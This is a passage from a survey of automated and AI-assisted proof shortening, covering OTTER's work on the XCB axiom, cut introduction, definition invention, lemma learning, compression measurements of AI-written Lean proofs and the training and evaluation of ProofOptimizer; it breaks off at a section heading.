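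```
x ≡ (((x ≡ y) ≡ (z ≡ y)) ≡ z)
```

In *Vanquishing the XCB Question*, Wos, Ulrich and Fitelson (2002) explain how they used OTTER to answer whether XCB is a single axiom, a question that had been open for a quarter of a century. To show that it is, it is enough to derive symmetry, (x ≡ y) ≡ (y ≡ x), and transitivity, (x ≡ y) ≡ ((y ≡ z) ≡ (x ≡ z)).

Symmetry, a seven-symbol formula, was the obstacle, so Wos and colleagues made all fifteen of the basic seven-symbol theorems intermediate targets. They reasoned that short formulas are often easier to prove and that any proofs they found could be used in the next run. After each run, they added the steps of the new proofs to the hints and to the starting clauses. They also ran two kinds of search side by side, one that mostly selected light clauses and one that worked through the consequences of XCB level by level.

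To keep the search small, they had told OTTER to discard any formula containing a part of the form t ≡ t. This was a mistake, because it kept OTTER from proving some of the targets. Without the ban, the search that preferred light clauses proved four more targets. The level-by-level search then proved another two, after about 45 and 78 hours of computing. The steps of these two proofs enabled OTTER to prove symmetry in the next run.

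Those proofs had used earlier results as starting clauses. Wos and colleagues next removed everything except XCB and kept the old steps only as hints. In about fifteen minutes OTTER produced a 71-step proof of transitivity, with symmetry as its 66th step. This settled the question, and the group turned to shortening the proof.

Wos and colleagues wanted one proof that established symmetry, transitivity and reflexivity (x ≡ x) without repeating any steps. With the existing settings, it would have had 72 steps. With ancestor subsumption, OTTER found joint proofs of 49, 46, 48, 47 and then 42 steps within a quarter of an hour. They then used the steps of each shorter proof as hints for the next run and blocked steps one at a time. When this stopped working, they turned to cramming, first with the steps for transitivity and later with those for symmetry.

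OTTER's shortest proof of symmetry and transitivity had 26 steps. Wos and colleagues then removed one more step themselves, "with some thought", which left 25. One further detachment adds reflexivity, so the joint proof of all three properties went from 42 steps to 26. They left open whether 24 steps would be enough for symmetry and transitivity.

The search also showed that XCB is stronger than earlier researchers had believed. They thought it was too weak because every theorem they derived from it seemed to contain a copy of XCB. Their guess was reasonable, since all 1,494 theorems on the first five levels contain one, and so do all but one of the 319,493 on the sixth. The exception, (x ≡ y) ≡ (x ≡ y), is a counterexample that hardly anyone would have found by hand. The proof itself is also beyond hand calculation. Two of its formulas have 47 symbols each, and one typical detachment requires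 matching formulas that grow to 2,919 symbols after substitution.

### Programs against Meredith

XCB had no human proof to beat. Meredith's own single axiom does. He found it in the early 1950s for ordinary propositional logic, with "implies" and "not" as the only connectives:

```
((((x → y) → (¬z → ¬u)) → z) → v) → ((v → x) → (u → x))
```

According to Wos, Meredith's proof that everything else follows from this formula has, in effect, 41 steps, and the Argonne group found one with 38. *Lemmas* (Rawson, Wernhard and colleagues, 2023) gives Meredith's proof 40 steps, but it counts only the steps that lead to the hardest of the three formulas he had to derive, and it explains that the published figure includes the other two. So the program improved on a published proof by a master of the subject, but only by three steps and after people had spent years developing the methods.

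The Argonne group also looked for proofs that were simpler in other ways, and these were longer. Seventeen of Meredith's steps contain double negations, and a proof that avoids them takes 51 steps. His formulas use up to seven different variables, and a proof that never uses more than five takes 68 steps.

The clearest win for a machine concerns another axiom of Łukasiewicz's, ((p → q) → r) → ((r → p) → (s → p)). It is the shortest single axiom for the part of propositional logic that uses only "implies". Łukasiewicz found it in 1936 and showed that it implies three formulas from which the rest was known to follow. The hardest of them, known as Syll, is (p → q) → ((q → r) → (p → r)). Meredith shortened the proof by one detachment in 1963, and Wos later used cramming to shorten Meredith's version. Wernhard and Bibel examined the two human proofs in detail and compared them with the output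 of several programs:

| Proof | Detachments for Syll | For all three formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz, published 1948 | 32 | 34 |
| Meredith, 1963 | 31 | 33 |
| Prover9, two input orders | 93 and 94 | |
| The same proofs after clean-up | 84 and 80 | |
| Wernhard and Bibel's program SGCD | 22 | 29 |

Prover9's proofs are about three times as long as the human ones, and simplifying them did little to close the gap. Wernhard and Bibel removed premises whose content did not affect the conclusion and replaced parts of each proof with smaller parts that served the same purpose. This saved 9 steps in one proof and 14 in the other. Such changes did not turn an 80-step proof into a 22-step one, which has a different structure.

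The 22-step proof came from SGCD, which builds proof structures such as D(D(2,1),1) directly instead of using resolution. It works from small structures to large ones and rejects any in which the formulas fail to match. There are far too many structures to try them all, so the order matters. Wernhard and Bibel had noticed that when Łukasiewicz and Meredith used a result they had just proved, the other premise was often something that had already appeared within the proof of that result. SGCD can search in the same way, extending a proof only by combining it with itself or with one of its parts.

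At eight detachments from a single axiom, this rule leaves 2,027,025 of 4,395,855 structures, and the saving increases with length. The rule excludes some valid proofs, possibly including the shortest. It was worthwhile for Syll, since SGCD found the 22-step proof in a few seconds. Wernhard and Bibel then added the other two formulas by further enumeration. They print the result in Meredith's notation, which makes the total easy to check. Its lines contain 29 detachments, 22 of them needed for Syll.

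In an unusual division of labour, people observed how two good logicians built their proofs and set limits on the size and number of formulas to keep. The program then followed the logicians' habit much further than they could, and produced a proof that neither of them had found.

The same approach has not found a shorter proof than Meredith's from his own axiom. Rawson and colleagues report that SGCD derived Syll from the axiom in 46 steps, compared with 40 for Meredith and 74 for the first automated proof. Wos obtained that automated proof in 2000 by passing results and ideas between several runs of OTTER. SGCD's run was much more automatic. It generated 98,198 candidate lemmas, sorted them by general features such as their size and their resemblance to the goal, and searched again with the first 2,900, all in about four and a half minutes. But success depended on the settings in ways that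 Rawson and colleagues couldn't explain. For example, using 2,900 lemmas worked, but many other numbers did not. Choosing such a number is a human contribution, even if it involves no mathematical idea.

Metamath has a public list of the shortest known condensed-detachment proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and its records have continued to fall. Discher (2022) submitted shorter versions of 17 proofs in *My contribution to Metamath's mmsolitaire project*. By the list's count, one fell from 609 steps to 479 and another from 2,127 to 1,883. A later project report, *rwth1392 extension 2025* (2025), records 62 more reductions, which saved 2,144 steps in total. These reductions were found even though the theorems are elementary and people had already been trying to shorten their proofs, so even a record proof may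 be much longer than the shortest possible one.

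## Shortening a proof by introducing lemmas and definitions

The provers in the previous section mostly shortened proofs by finding a better sequence of steps. Introducing a lemma or definition that the original proof doesn't contain can shorten it far more.

Suppose that P is a property of whole numbers, that P(0) holds, and that P(x) implies P(x+1) for every x. Proving P(1024) directly takes 1,024 steps, each of which applies the implication once. The direct proof never proves the same thing twice, so it contains no repetition to remove. But someone who proves ten general lemmas on the way needs only 21 steps:

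```
Assumption:  P(x) implies P(x+1)
Lemma 1:     P(x) implies P(x+2)       use the assumption twice
Lemma 2:     P(x) implies P(x+4)       use lemma 1 twice
Lemma 3:     P(x) implies P(x+8)       use lemma 2 twice
...
Lemma 10:    P(x) implies P(x+1024)    use lemma 9 twice
Conclusion:  P(1024)                   use lemma 10 once, with x = 0
```

Extending the proofs to P(2048) would add two steps to this one and 1,024 to the direct one. Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014) use this example in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* and compare the shorter proof to writing a number in binary and the direct proof to writing it in unary (tally marks).

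### What it costs to remove a lemma

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen stated the rule in 1935. If A follows from some assumptions Γ, and C follows from assumptions Δ together with A, then C follows from Γ and Δ alone:

```
Γ ⊢ A        Δ, A ⊢ C
----------------------
       Γ, Δ ⊢ C
```

In the cut rule, A is the lemma, and it doesn't appear in the rule's conclusion. Gentzen proved that, in the standard calculi, anything provable with cuts is also provable without them. His procedure for removing a cut moves it up through the proof until the steps just above it are the ones that introduced the lemma, then replaces it with cuts on the lemma's parts. If the lemma is "B implies D", the new cuts are on B and on D. The process ends because the parts keep getting simpler.

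Removing a lemma means copying its proof everywhere the lemma was used. Without lemma 10, the proof above uses lemma 9 twice. Without lemma 9 as well, it uses lemma 8 four times, and so on down to 1,024 uses of the assumption. Richard Statman in 1979 and Vladimir Orevkov in 1982 found theorems whose proofs grow much faster. These theorems have proofs of length n with cuts, but their shortest cut-free proofs grow like a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The first five towers are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and a number with 19,729 digits. Aryal recounts that in 1984 the philosopher George Boolos gave an example of a single inference whose derivation with lemmas fits on a few pages, while any cut-free derivation is too long to write down in the physical universe.

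Cut-free proofs are much easier for a computer to search for, because every formula in them is part of the theorem or an instance of a part, so the program never has to invent one. According to Hetzl and colleagues, this is why most automatic provers look only for cut-free proofs, and they count resolution as essentially one of these methods. Resolution can handle the doubling example, because combining the clause "not P(x), or P(x+1)" with a copy of itself gives "not P(x), or P(x+2)". It doesn't produce lemmas with a more complex logical structure, so those have to come from somewhere else.

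### Working backwards from a finished proof

Cut introduction starts with a cut-free proof and looks for the lemmas that would have shortened it. Simply reversing Gentzen's procedure is hopeless, as Hetzl and colleagues explain, partly because some of its steps throw away a piece of the proof, which a program going backwards would have to guess. They work instead from the list of values at which the proof uses each general assumption. A direct proof of P(4), for example, uses "P(x) implies P(x+1)" at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The method then has four steps:

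1. Describe the list more compactly. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 are the values of a and a+1 when a is 0 or 2.
2. Read off what the lemma has to do. It should follow from the assumption at a and a+1, and the rest of the proof should need it only at a = 0 and a = 2.
3. Write down a formula that meets these conditions. Joining the two instances with "and" always works, which here gives "P(a) implies P(a+1), and P(a+1) implies P(a+2)".
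4. Simplify the formula. Here it reduces to "P(a) implies P(a+2)", which is lemma 1 above.

The last step, simplifying the lemma, matters because an unsimplified lemma can make the whole proof longer even though the proof uses fewer instances. A proof with only four instances gains nothing, but for P(1024), ten choices between two values generate all 1,024 instances. Hetzl and colleagues proved that their method can shorten proofs exponentially. It can't achieve the savings in Statman's and Orevkov's examples, because those savings require lemmas that alternate "for every" with "there exists", and the method only produces lemmas of the form "for every x".

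*On the Generation of Quantified Lemmas* (Ebner, Hetzl and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to proofs with equations and to lemmas with several variables. In one case study, the program was given a proof about a lattice, a structure with two operations that behave like "minimum" and "maximum", and it generated the notion of a partial order. It arrived at this standard concept just by searching for a compact description of a list of terms. Ebner and colleagues suggest that such methods could reveal whether the concepts mathematicians settled on are the best way to compress their proofs, though one chosen example doesn't answer that.

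General lemmas can also shorten the condensed-detachment proofs of the previous section. Meredith's numbered lines let a proof cite an earlier result instead of deriving it again, but this only removes identical subproofs. *CD Tools* (2022), which describes the software that includes SGCD, explains how to shorten proofs further with lemmas that have parameters. The software finds these lemmas with a compression program written for XML documents.

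### Inventing definitions

Definitions shorten the formulas in a proof rather than the chain of inferences. The program in *Automated Proof Compression by Invention of New Definitions* (Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban, 2010) searches for the definition that most reduces the total number of symbols, including those in the definition itself. It applies that definition wherever it can, then repeats the search until no new definition would reduce the total.

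The term f(f(...f(a)...)) with 1,024 copies of f has 1,025 symbols. A definition d(X) that stands for m copies of f takes m + 4 symbols and, when m divides 1,024, shortens the term to 1,024/m + 1 symbols. The combined length of the definition and the term is smallest at m = 32, where it is 69 symbols. Nested definitions reduce the total to 37 if d₁ stands for four copies of f, d₂ for four copies of d₁, and so on up to d₄.

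The shortened proof may no longer be a proof in the strict sense. From "a or b" and "not a", resolution derives b. If the program has replaced "a or b" with a new symbol d, resolution cannot derive b from d and "not a". Vyskočil and colleagues therefore read each step as expanding the definitions, making the inference and folding the definitions back in. The proof is shorter to read, but a checker still has to do all the work of the original. They admit that it is hard to say what makes a definition mathematically worthwhile, so they use the number of symbols saved, which is at least well defined.

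### Learning which lemmas people would choose

A program can instead learn from the lemmas that people have chosen. In *REFACTOR*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) took proofs from Metamath's main library and replaced each citation of a theorem, one at a time, with that theorem's own proof. They then trained a neural network to mark which steps of the expanded proof had been inserted. The theorems in the test set never appeared as targets in training, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing them.

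The network marked exactly the right steps in 19.6% of test cases, compared with 1.7% for a method that extracts whatever repeats most often. This suggests that the lemmas people choose are not simply the most frequent patterns.

Zhou and colleagues also collected valid theorems that the network had extracted but that weren't in the library, 1,907 from the enlarged proofs and 16 from the proofs as people had written them. Rewriting the library with these theorems changed 14,092 of its 27,220 proofs and saved about 400,000 steps. The 16 theorems were used an average of 733.5 times each, but one of them accounts for 8,594 of the 11,736 uses. Only 684 of all 1,923 new theorems were used at all. The useful ones also helped an automatic prover find new proofs. After training on the rewritten library, it proved 632 of 2,720 test theorems, up from 557, and 31% of its proofs used at least one of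 the new theorems.

Language models can also propose lemmas directly. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, that splits machine-generated Lean proofs into separate lemmas. The agent can turn a fragment of a proof into a standalone theorem, search mathlib for existing results and check each change in Lean. Splitting a proof makes it more modular, but reduces the total length only if the lemmas are reused.

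*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems designed to build reusable libraries and found that they often didn't reuse what they had learned. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle and had learned over 20,000 lemmas while working on competition problems. In the logs of its successful attempts, only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in two. Counting lemmas that kept their name but changed their text raises the number to six.

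LEGO-Prover solved more problems than earlier systems, so the improvement must have come from something else. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 12 problems with all sharing between problems switched off, and it solved only one fewer. They think LEGO-Prover benefits mainly from breaking a problem into parts and retrying the parts that fail. The other system, TroVE, writes Python functions. It reused them successfully three times in 3,201 questions, and it did better with reuse disabled on three of the four subjects tested.

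Those experiments were small and used language models that are now old. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also acknowledge that the test problems may have had little in common. Metamath's library contains many related theorems, while competition problems are meant to differ from one another. A lemma's value therefore depends on what else there is to prove, and a test that asks for a shorter proof of one isolated theorem does little to reward finding a widely useful lemma.

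### How well AI-written proofs use their lemmas

Aryal measured how much lemmas shorten the Lean proofs that people and AI systems actually write. The main AI corpus is a random sample of 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library, with about 36,000 theorems. The three smaller ones are a formalization of sphere packing by Math Inc's Gauss, AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition and Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The human proofs come from mathlib and from two research projects, on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series and on turning a sphere inside out. Aryal measured only proof terms with at least ten steps.

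In a Lean proof, a cut is usually a line that begins with "have" and states an intermediate claim, such as hz in the earlier proof that x ≤ z + 1. A claim can shorten a proof only if the proof uses it at least twice and the repetition it removes is longer than the text added by naming it. By Aryal's count, a claim with a proof of size s, used u times, shortens the whole proof when (u − 1)s > u + 1.

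Many intermediate claims don't shorten the proof they appear in. When every claim is replaced by its proof wherever it is used, 40% of OpenAI's proofs get smaller, compared with 13% of mathlib's. The difference is mostly because OpenAI's proofs contain claims much more often. Among proofs with at least one claim, about 85% of OpenAI's and 76% of mathlib's get smaller. So human authors also write claims that make a proof longer, presumably because they make it easier to follow.

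A separate question is how many opportunities for compression an author has missed. Aryal first removes every cut from a proof and calls the resulting size S. Two more sizes come from putting cuts back:

- G is the size after naming every repeated subproof that pays for its name, whether or not the author had named it. The *available* compression is log₂(S/G).
- A is the size after restoring only those of the author's own claims that pay. The *realized* compression is log₂(S/A).

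Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps without cuts and 500 with the best naming found (G). One bit of compression is available, since the proof can be halved. If the author's own claims shorten it to 707 steps, they realize half a bit, or 50% of the available compression. For a whole corpus, Aryal divides the total realized compression by the total available. G may not be the smallest possible size, so these shares are, if anything, too high.

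| Source of the proofs | Number of proofs | Larger with their claims | Share of compression realized | Same share, proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 143,439 | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research | 3,195 | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 25,927 | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing | 3,553 | 50% | 14% | 33% |
| Putnam | 353 | 67% | 30% | |
| IMO | 29 | 55% | 33% | |

The last column, which excludes automation, is the fairer comparison, because no author can name a subproof inside the repetitive certificates that automatic tactics produce. A corpus that relies on automation therefore scores badly whatever its author does. Without automation, the gap between OpenAI and mathlib is smaller but still clear, while the human research projects are no longer distinguishable from mathlib when individual projects are compared. OpenAI's model thus states many claims that do not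 shorten its proofs and fails to name many subproofs that repeat. The available compression is modest, however, averaging 0.115 bits in OpenAI's proofs and 0.039 in mathlib's, enough to shorten a proof by about 8% and 3% respectively.

Several of Aryal's first impressions were not confirmed by closer checks. OpenAI's proofs seemed slightly more compressible by their own claims than mathlib's, but the difference disappeared in proofs without automation. OpenAI's library also seemed to save more than mathlib by reusing lemmas across a project when 67 projects had been compiled, but the difference was no longer significant with 94. The human research projects had just as many unused assumptions, which had first looked like a mark of machine writing.

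A comparison of the kinds of step in each library held up better. Aryal stripped the names from every step and found that OpenAI's mix of steps was 5.8 times as far from mathlib's as random samples of mathlib were from the rest of it. Treating each automatic certificate as a single step reduced this ratio to 3.7. The two libraries cover different mathematics, though, and the comparison doesn't control for that.

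Mathlib is also a demanding standard because reviewers shorten and rewrite contributions before accepting them, whereas the model's output is unedited. Mathlib's authors state lemmas in general form for others to use, while most of the AI projects aim at one result. The human research projects are closer to the AI projects in purpose and polish, and their share of proofs that are made larger by their claims is about halfway between mathlib's and OpenAI's. But there are only 11 compiled human research projects, from two efforts, against 1,193 for mathlib.

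Aryal points out that the measure detects only identical subproofs. The direct proof of P(1024) contains none, so its available compression would be zero, even though ten general lemmas shorten it about fiftyfold. Nobody has yet measured at this scale how well AI systems find such general lemmas.

### Mathematics as compression

Aryal looked for compression inside single proofs. A library saves much more by letting theorems and definitions build on one another. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that the mathematics people care about differs from the vast number of other valid deductions because nested definitions and lemmas can compress it.

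In their model, a piece of mathematics is a string of primitive symbols, and a definition or lemma is a macro, meaning a new symbol that stands for a longer string. Their central quantity is f(s), the largest r such that every string of up to r primitive symbols can be rewritten with at most s symbols once the macros are available. They study two cases:

- **Order doesn't matter.** With a single primitive symbol, a string is just a number in tally marks. Macros for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on give ordinary place notation. With 27 symbols one can then write every number up to 1,998, because no smaller number has digits that add up to more than 27. In general f(s) grows exponentially, although only about log r macros stand for strings of length r or less.
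- **Order matters.** With n primitive symbols there are nʳ strings of length r. If the number of macros of each length grows only polynomially, there aren't enough short expressions to cover so many strings, and f(s) grows no faster than a constant times s. Faster growth requires exponentially many macros, far too many for anyone to remember.

Formal proofs are strings in which order matters, so one might expect mathematics to resemble the case with poor compression. To find out, Aksenov and colleagues measured three things for each of some 460,000 entries in an October 2025 version of mathlib. The written length is the number of tokens in the entry's source text. The expanded length is the number of primitive symbols left after replacing every reference with its full content. The depth is the number of layers of references between the entry and the primitives. The models make different predictions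 about how these are related:

| | Expanded length as depth grows | Written length as depth grows | Expanded length as written length grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order ignored, few macros | Exponential | Constant | Exponential, except for the macros themselves |
| Order matters, polynomially many macros | Almost no nesting | Almost no nesting | Proportional |
| Order matters, exponentially many macros | Exponential | Quadratic | Slower than exponential |
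| Measured in mathlib | Exponential | Roughly constant | Exponential |

In mathlib the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer, just as each lemma in the doubling example covers twice the distance of the one before. But the median written length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens up to a depth of around 300. The longest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, would take about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols to write out in full. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics behaves like the compressible case and is a small fraction of what could be formally proved.

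The measurements are striking, but they support the conclusion less firmly than the table suggests. The model with few macros matches the last column only if many of mathlib's entries count as ordinary strings rather than macros, and Aksenov and colleagues say they can't yet identify which entries are macros. Exponential growth with depth would also be expected in almost any library whose entries are short and can cite earlier ones repeatedly. Showing that compressibility is special to human mathematics would require measuring some other kind of mathematics, but they rely instead on a theoretical argument: the shortest proof that a typical complicated logical formula can never be true is believed to be exponentially long, and no set of definitions could shorten it much. They did not test a library written by AI, an obvious comparison now that several exist.

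They also propose using compression to tell AI systems which theorems are worth pursuing. One of their scores divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement, so that a short claim with a long proof scores highly. They show that it is easy to construct uninteresting theorems with high scores. One example is the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. A short definition can specify an enormous k, but any proof of the statement within the system must be at least about √k symbols long, whatever definitions one adds. The score is therefore huge, though hardly anyone would find the theorem interesting. They suggest, but have not tested, giving more credit to results that other high-scoring results depend on, much as Google ranks web pages.

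A companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), recommends that AI systems measure compressibility as they explore and favour areas where it is high. It points out that even a system a billion times faster than a person could not handle a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps. It also suggests that self-contained, reusable lemmas are harder to achieve in analysis than in algebra. If so, a model could score better on a shortening test in algebra than in analysis for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

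## How language models learn to shorten proofs

Language models first shortened formal proofs as a by-product of proving theorems. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever trained GPT-f, a model that writes Metamath proofs. Gu and colleagues count 23 of its verified proofs as shorter than the library's. A year later Jesse Michael Han and colleagues trained a similar model for Lean, and more than a third of the proofs it found were shorter than mathlib's. That figure covers only the theorems the model proved, which were probably the easier ones, so it is weak evidence about mathlib as a whole.

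ImProver (2024), by Ahuja, Avigad, Tetali and Welleck, prompts GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to improve a finished Lean proof by some measure, such as length or readability. The prompt includes retrieved reference material and states what remains to be proved after each tactic, which a Lean script leaves implicit. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) retested the system on theorems with human-written proofs, allowing sixteen attempts at each. ImProver shortened 17% of the proofs and removed an average of 0.355 tactics per proof, barely more than the 0.336 that GPT-4o removed without it. It helped more with dividing proofs into separate subproofs, adding an average of 0.088 subproofs per proof, compared with 0.034 for GPT-4o alone.

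### Training on the model's own successes

AI provers write much longer proofs than people do, and Gu and colleagues built ProofOptimizer to shorten those. Their main obstacle was a lack of examples, since hardly anyone publishes a long proof together with a shorter version. They therefore generated long proofs in bulk and let the model find the shorter versions itself:

1. They took problems with written solutions from a large public collection and discarded the simple calculations.
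2. A language model turned each solution into a Lean outline, usually of two to ten steps, with the details left blank.
3. Each step became a theorem in its own right, which gave 518,000 theorems. Gu and colleagues discarded those that standard automatic tactics could prove at once, leaving 307,000.
4. Goedel-Prover-V2, an AI prover with 32 billion parameters, made four attempts at each theorem and proved 145,000 of them.

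ProofOptimizer is a much smaller model, with seven billion parameters. Gu and colleagues trained it in two ways. In the first, called expert iteration, the model writes four shorter versions of every proof and Lean discards the invalid ones. If the shortest valid version saves at least 20%, it is added to the training data, paired with the proof it came from. The threshold is meant to stop the model from learning trivial edits. The model trains on these pairs, and the next round starts from the shortened proofs. From the second round on, the data also pair each new version with the original proof, so the model sees larger cuts than it has made in a single rewrite. Expert iteration ran for three rounds.

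The second method is reinforcement learning, which Gu and colleagues applied after two rounds of expert iteration. If x is the given proof and y the model's version, the reward is

```
R(x, y) = (|x| − |y|) / |x|    if y is valid and no longer than x
R(x, y) = 0                    otherwise
```

where |x| is the number of tokens in x. Cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 earns 0.75. (The October 2025 version by Gu and colleagues prints the numerator the wrong way round, which would penalize every shortening.) The model makes eight attempts at a proof, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely in future.

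Neither method needs a person to write or judge a proof. But all the training proofs came from one prover, and in a forum discussion of the work by Gu and colleagues, Kim Morrison called this "a bit scary". A model trained this way may learn the flaws typical of that prover's proofs rather than how to shorten proofs in general.

### Scoring the best of several attempts

A language model can give a different answer each time, so Gu and colleagues score the best of k attempts. An attempt that is invalid or longer than the original counts as having the original's length, since one can always keep the original. The smallest length among the k attempts is min@k, and the fraction it saves is red@k:

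```
red@k = 1 − min@k / |p|
```

where p is the original proof. Suppose that p has 200 tokens and that three attempts produce a valid proof of 90 tokens, an invalid one of 40 and a valid one of 250. The attempts count as 90, 200 and 200, so min@3 is 90 and red@3 is 55%. Gu and colleagues average both scores over all the proofs in a test set.

The two test sets contain proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2. One has 194 proofs from miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school competition problems, and the other has 75 from PutnamBench, which draws on a competition for undergraduates. The table gives the average savings after a linter has already deleted the tactics that do nothing.

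| Model | miniF2F, red@1 | miniF2F, red@32 | PutnamBench, red@1 | PutnamBench, red@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| ProofOptimizer's base model | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| After expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

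A small specialized model clearly beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong general-purpose model in 2025. But even before any training in shortening proofs, the base model did about as well as Gemini when given 32 attempts. Much of the shortening therefore comes from making many attempts and using Lean to discard the failures. Training helped most with the first attempt. Reinforcement learning improved that attempt the most, but later attempts tended to resemble it and so added little. Gu and colleagues therefore used the expert-iteration model for their longest searches.

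### Repeated shortening

In each round of those searches, the model makes many attempts at a proof, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round. Gu and colleagues ran six rounds of 64 attempts and two of 1,024, a total of 2,432 attempts per proof.

| Stage | miniF2F, mean tokens | Average saving per proof | PutnamBench, mean tokens | Average saving per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
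| Original | 334 | | 1,468 | |
| After the linter | 302 | 9.2% | 1,359 | 7.4% |
| After round 1 | 144 | 76.6% | 1,123 | 34.8% |
| After round 6 | 104 | 83.1% | 969 | 47.1% |
| After round 8 | 75 | 87.9% | 811 | 57.2% |

The average savings in the bottom row, 87.9% and 57.2%, are larger than the savings in mean length. Mean length fell from 334 to 75 tokens in the first case, a saving of 78%, and from 1,468 to 811 in the second, a saving of 45%. The figures differ because the average saving counts every proof equally, whereas long proofs have more effect on the mean length. If one proof shrinks from 100 tokens to 10 and another from 1,000 to 700, the average saving is 60%, but the mean length falls by only 35%. The average saving exceeds the saving in mean length exactly when longer proofs tend to shrink by a smaller fraction.

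ProofOptimizer was much better at shortening short proofs than long ones. Many miniF2F proofs shrank to a single automatic tactic, which is rarely possible for a long proof. The model also made more mistakes on the longer PutnamBench proofs. In a separate run, 27% of its attempts on them were valid, compared with 63% on miniF2F.

Gu and colleagues tried to repair the invalid attempts by giving them to Goedel-Prover-V2 with Lean's error messages. The prover repaired 2,840 of 4,564 failures on miniF2F, but even after the linter had cleaned them up, only 137 of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best ProofOptimizer had already found. On PutnamBench it repaired 613 of 3,512, of which 11 were shorter. Most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals. In one printed example, the failed attempt used a single call to omega to finish, and the repair restored much of the original argument.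 Running ProofOptimizer for another 64 attempts shortened the proofs more than the repairs did.

The hardest test used Seed-Prover's proofs of four problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Problem | Original tokens | Shortened tokens | Saving | Speed-up in checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% | 1.02× |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% | 1.02× |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% | 1.25× |
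| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% | 1.81× |

Shortening the proofs took about 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors for each problem. The proofs were too long for the model to process at once, so Gu and colleagues had it shorten each lemma's proof separately and left the lemmas' statements unchanged. The proof of Problem 4, for example, still has all 88 lemmas and theorems. The model could not merge lemmas, drop them or prove the result in a different way, so the reduction in length shows how much padding the lemmas' proofs contained.

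### What the model changed

The other examples that Gu and colleagues print are similar. One problem gives three linear equations in a, b and c and asks for a proof that abc = −56. The original proof, at 214 tokens, expresses b and c in terms of a, finds all three numbers and multiplies them. The shortened one has 11 tokens:

```
  have : a = -4 := by linarith
  subst_vars
  nlinarith
```

The first line uses linarith, a procedure for linear arithmetic, to find the value of a. The second substitutes this value, and the third uses nlinarith, a related procedure that can also multiply, to prove the rest. The explicit algebra is gone, but the argument is not new.

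A 1990 Putnam problem defines a sequence by a recurrence and asks for a formula for its terms. The original proof uses induction with three starting cases and then applies the recurrence. The shortened proof makes the same argument and only removes nested restatements of the goal and long strings of speculative tactics, which cuts the length from 320 tokens to 34.

The largest saving in these examples is on a 1968 Putnam problem, which asks for a proof that the integral of x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1 equals 22/7 − π. The original proof takes 1,097 tokens. It divides the polynomials, splits the integral in two, checks that both parts are continuous and evaluates the second with the arctangent. The shortened version takes 76 tokens. It states the result of the division and uses automatic tactics for the rest. The short proof makes the division, the one step a student would have to think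 of, much easier to see, but that step was already in the original.

In another example, the shorter proof also has a simpler structure. The problem, from 2015, includes showing that 181 divides the term a₂₀₁₅ of a sequence. The original first proves that, for every n, aₙ₊₁₀ and −aₙ leave the same remainder when divided by 181, then uses this to show that 181 divides a₅, a₁₅, a₂₅ and so on. The shortened proof skips the first step and proves the divisibility directly by induction, which cuts the length from 324 tokens to 82. This goes slightly beyond clean-up, though the original already used induction and omega still does the arithmetic. Gu and colleagues print five pairs of proofs to illustrate shortening, and none of the shortened proofs introduces a mathematical idea missing from the original.

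### Speed and later training

Most of the shortened proofs are also faster to check, by more than 10% for 114 of the 194 miniF2F proofs and 50 of the 75 from PutnamBench. Others are far slower, often because they rely on brute-force search. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, timed ProofOptimizer's released proofs and found that checking times for those from miniF2F rose by an average of 13%, even though they fell by an average of 0.97 seconds. This can happen because a proof's checking time can't fall by more than 100% but can rise by any percentage. In the percentage average, one proof that goes from 0.5 to 5 seconds cancels out eighteen whose times are halved.

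Gu and colleagues had already tried to avoid short but slow proofs by running the same model again and keeping the attempt with the fewest heartbeats, Lean's unit of checking effort, instead of the fewest tokens. This removed such proofs from the miniF2F results, where the average heartbeat count fell from 36,300 to 10,400. The mean proof length rose from 75 to 96 tokens on miniF2F and from 811 to 904 on PutnamBench.

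Training on shorter proofs may also make a model better at proving theorems. Gu and colleagues trained one copy of their base model on proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, which averaged 147 tokens, and another on ProofOptimizer's versions of the same proofs, which averaged 85. The second copy scored about 2% higher at proving miniF2F theorems. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and a difference this small could easily depend on the details of training.

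### How much clean-up can save

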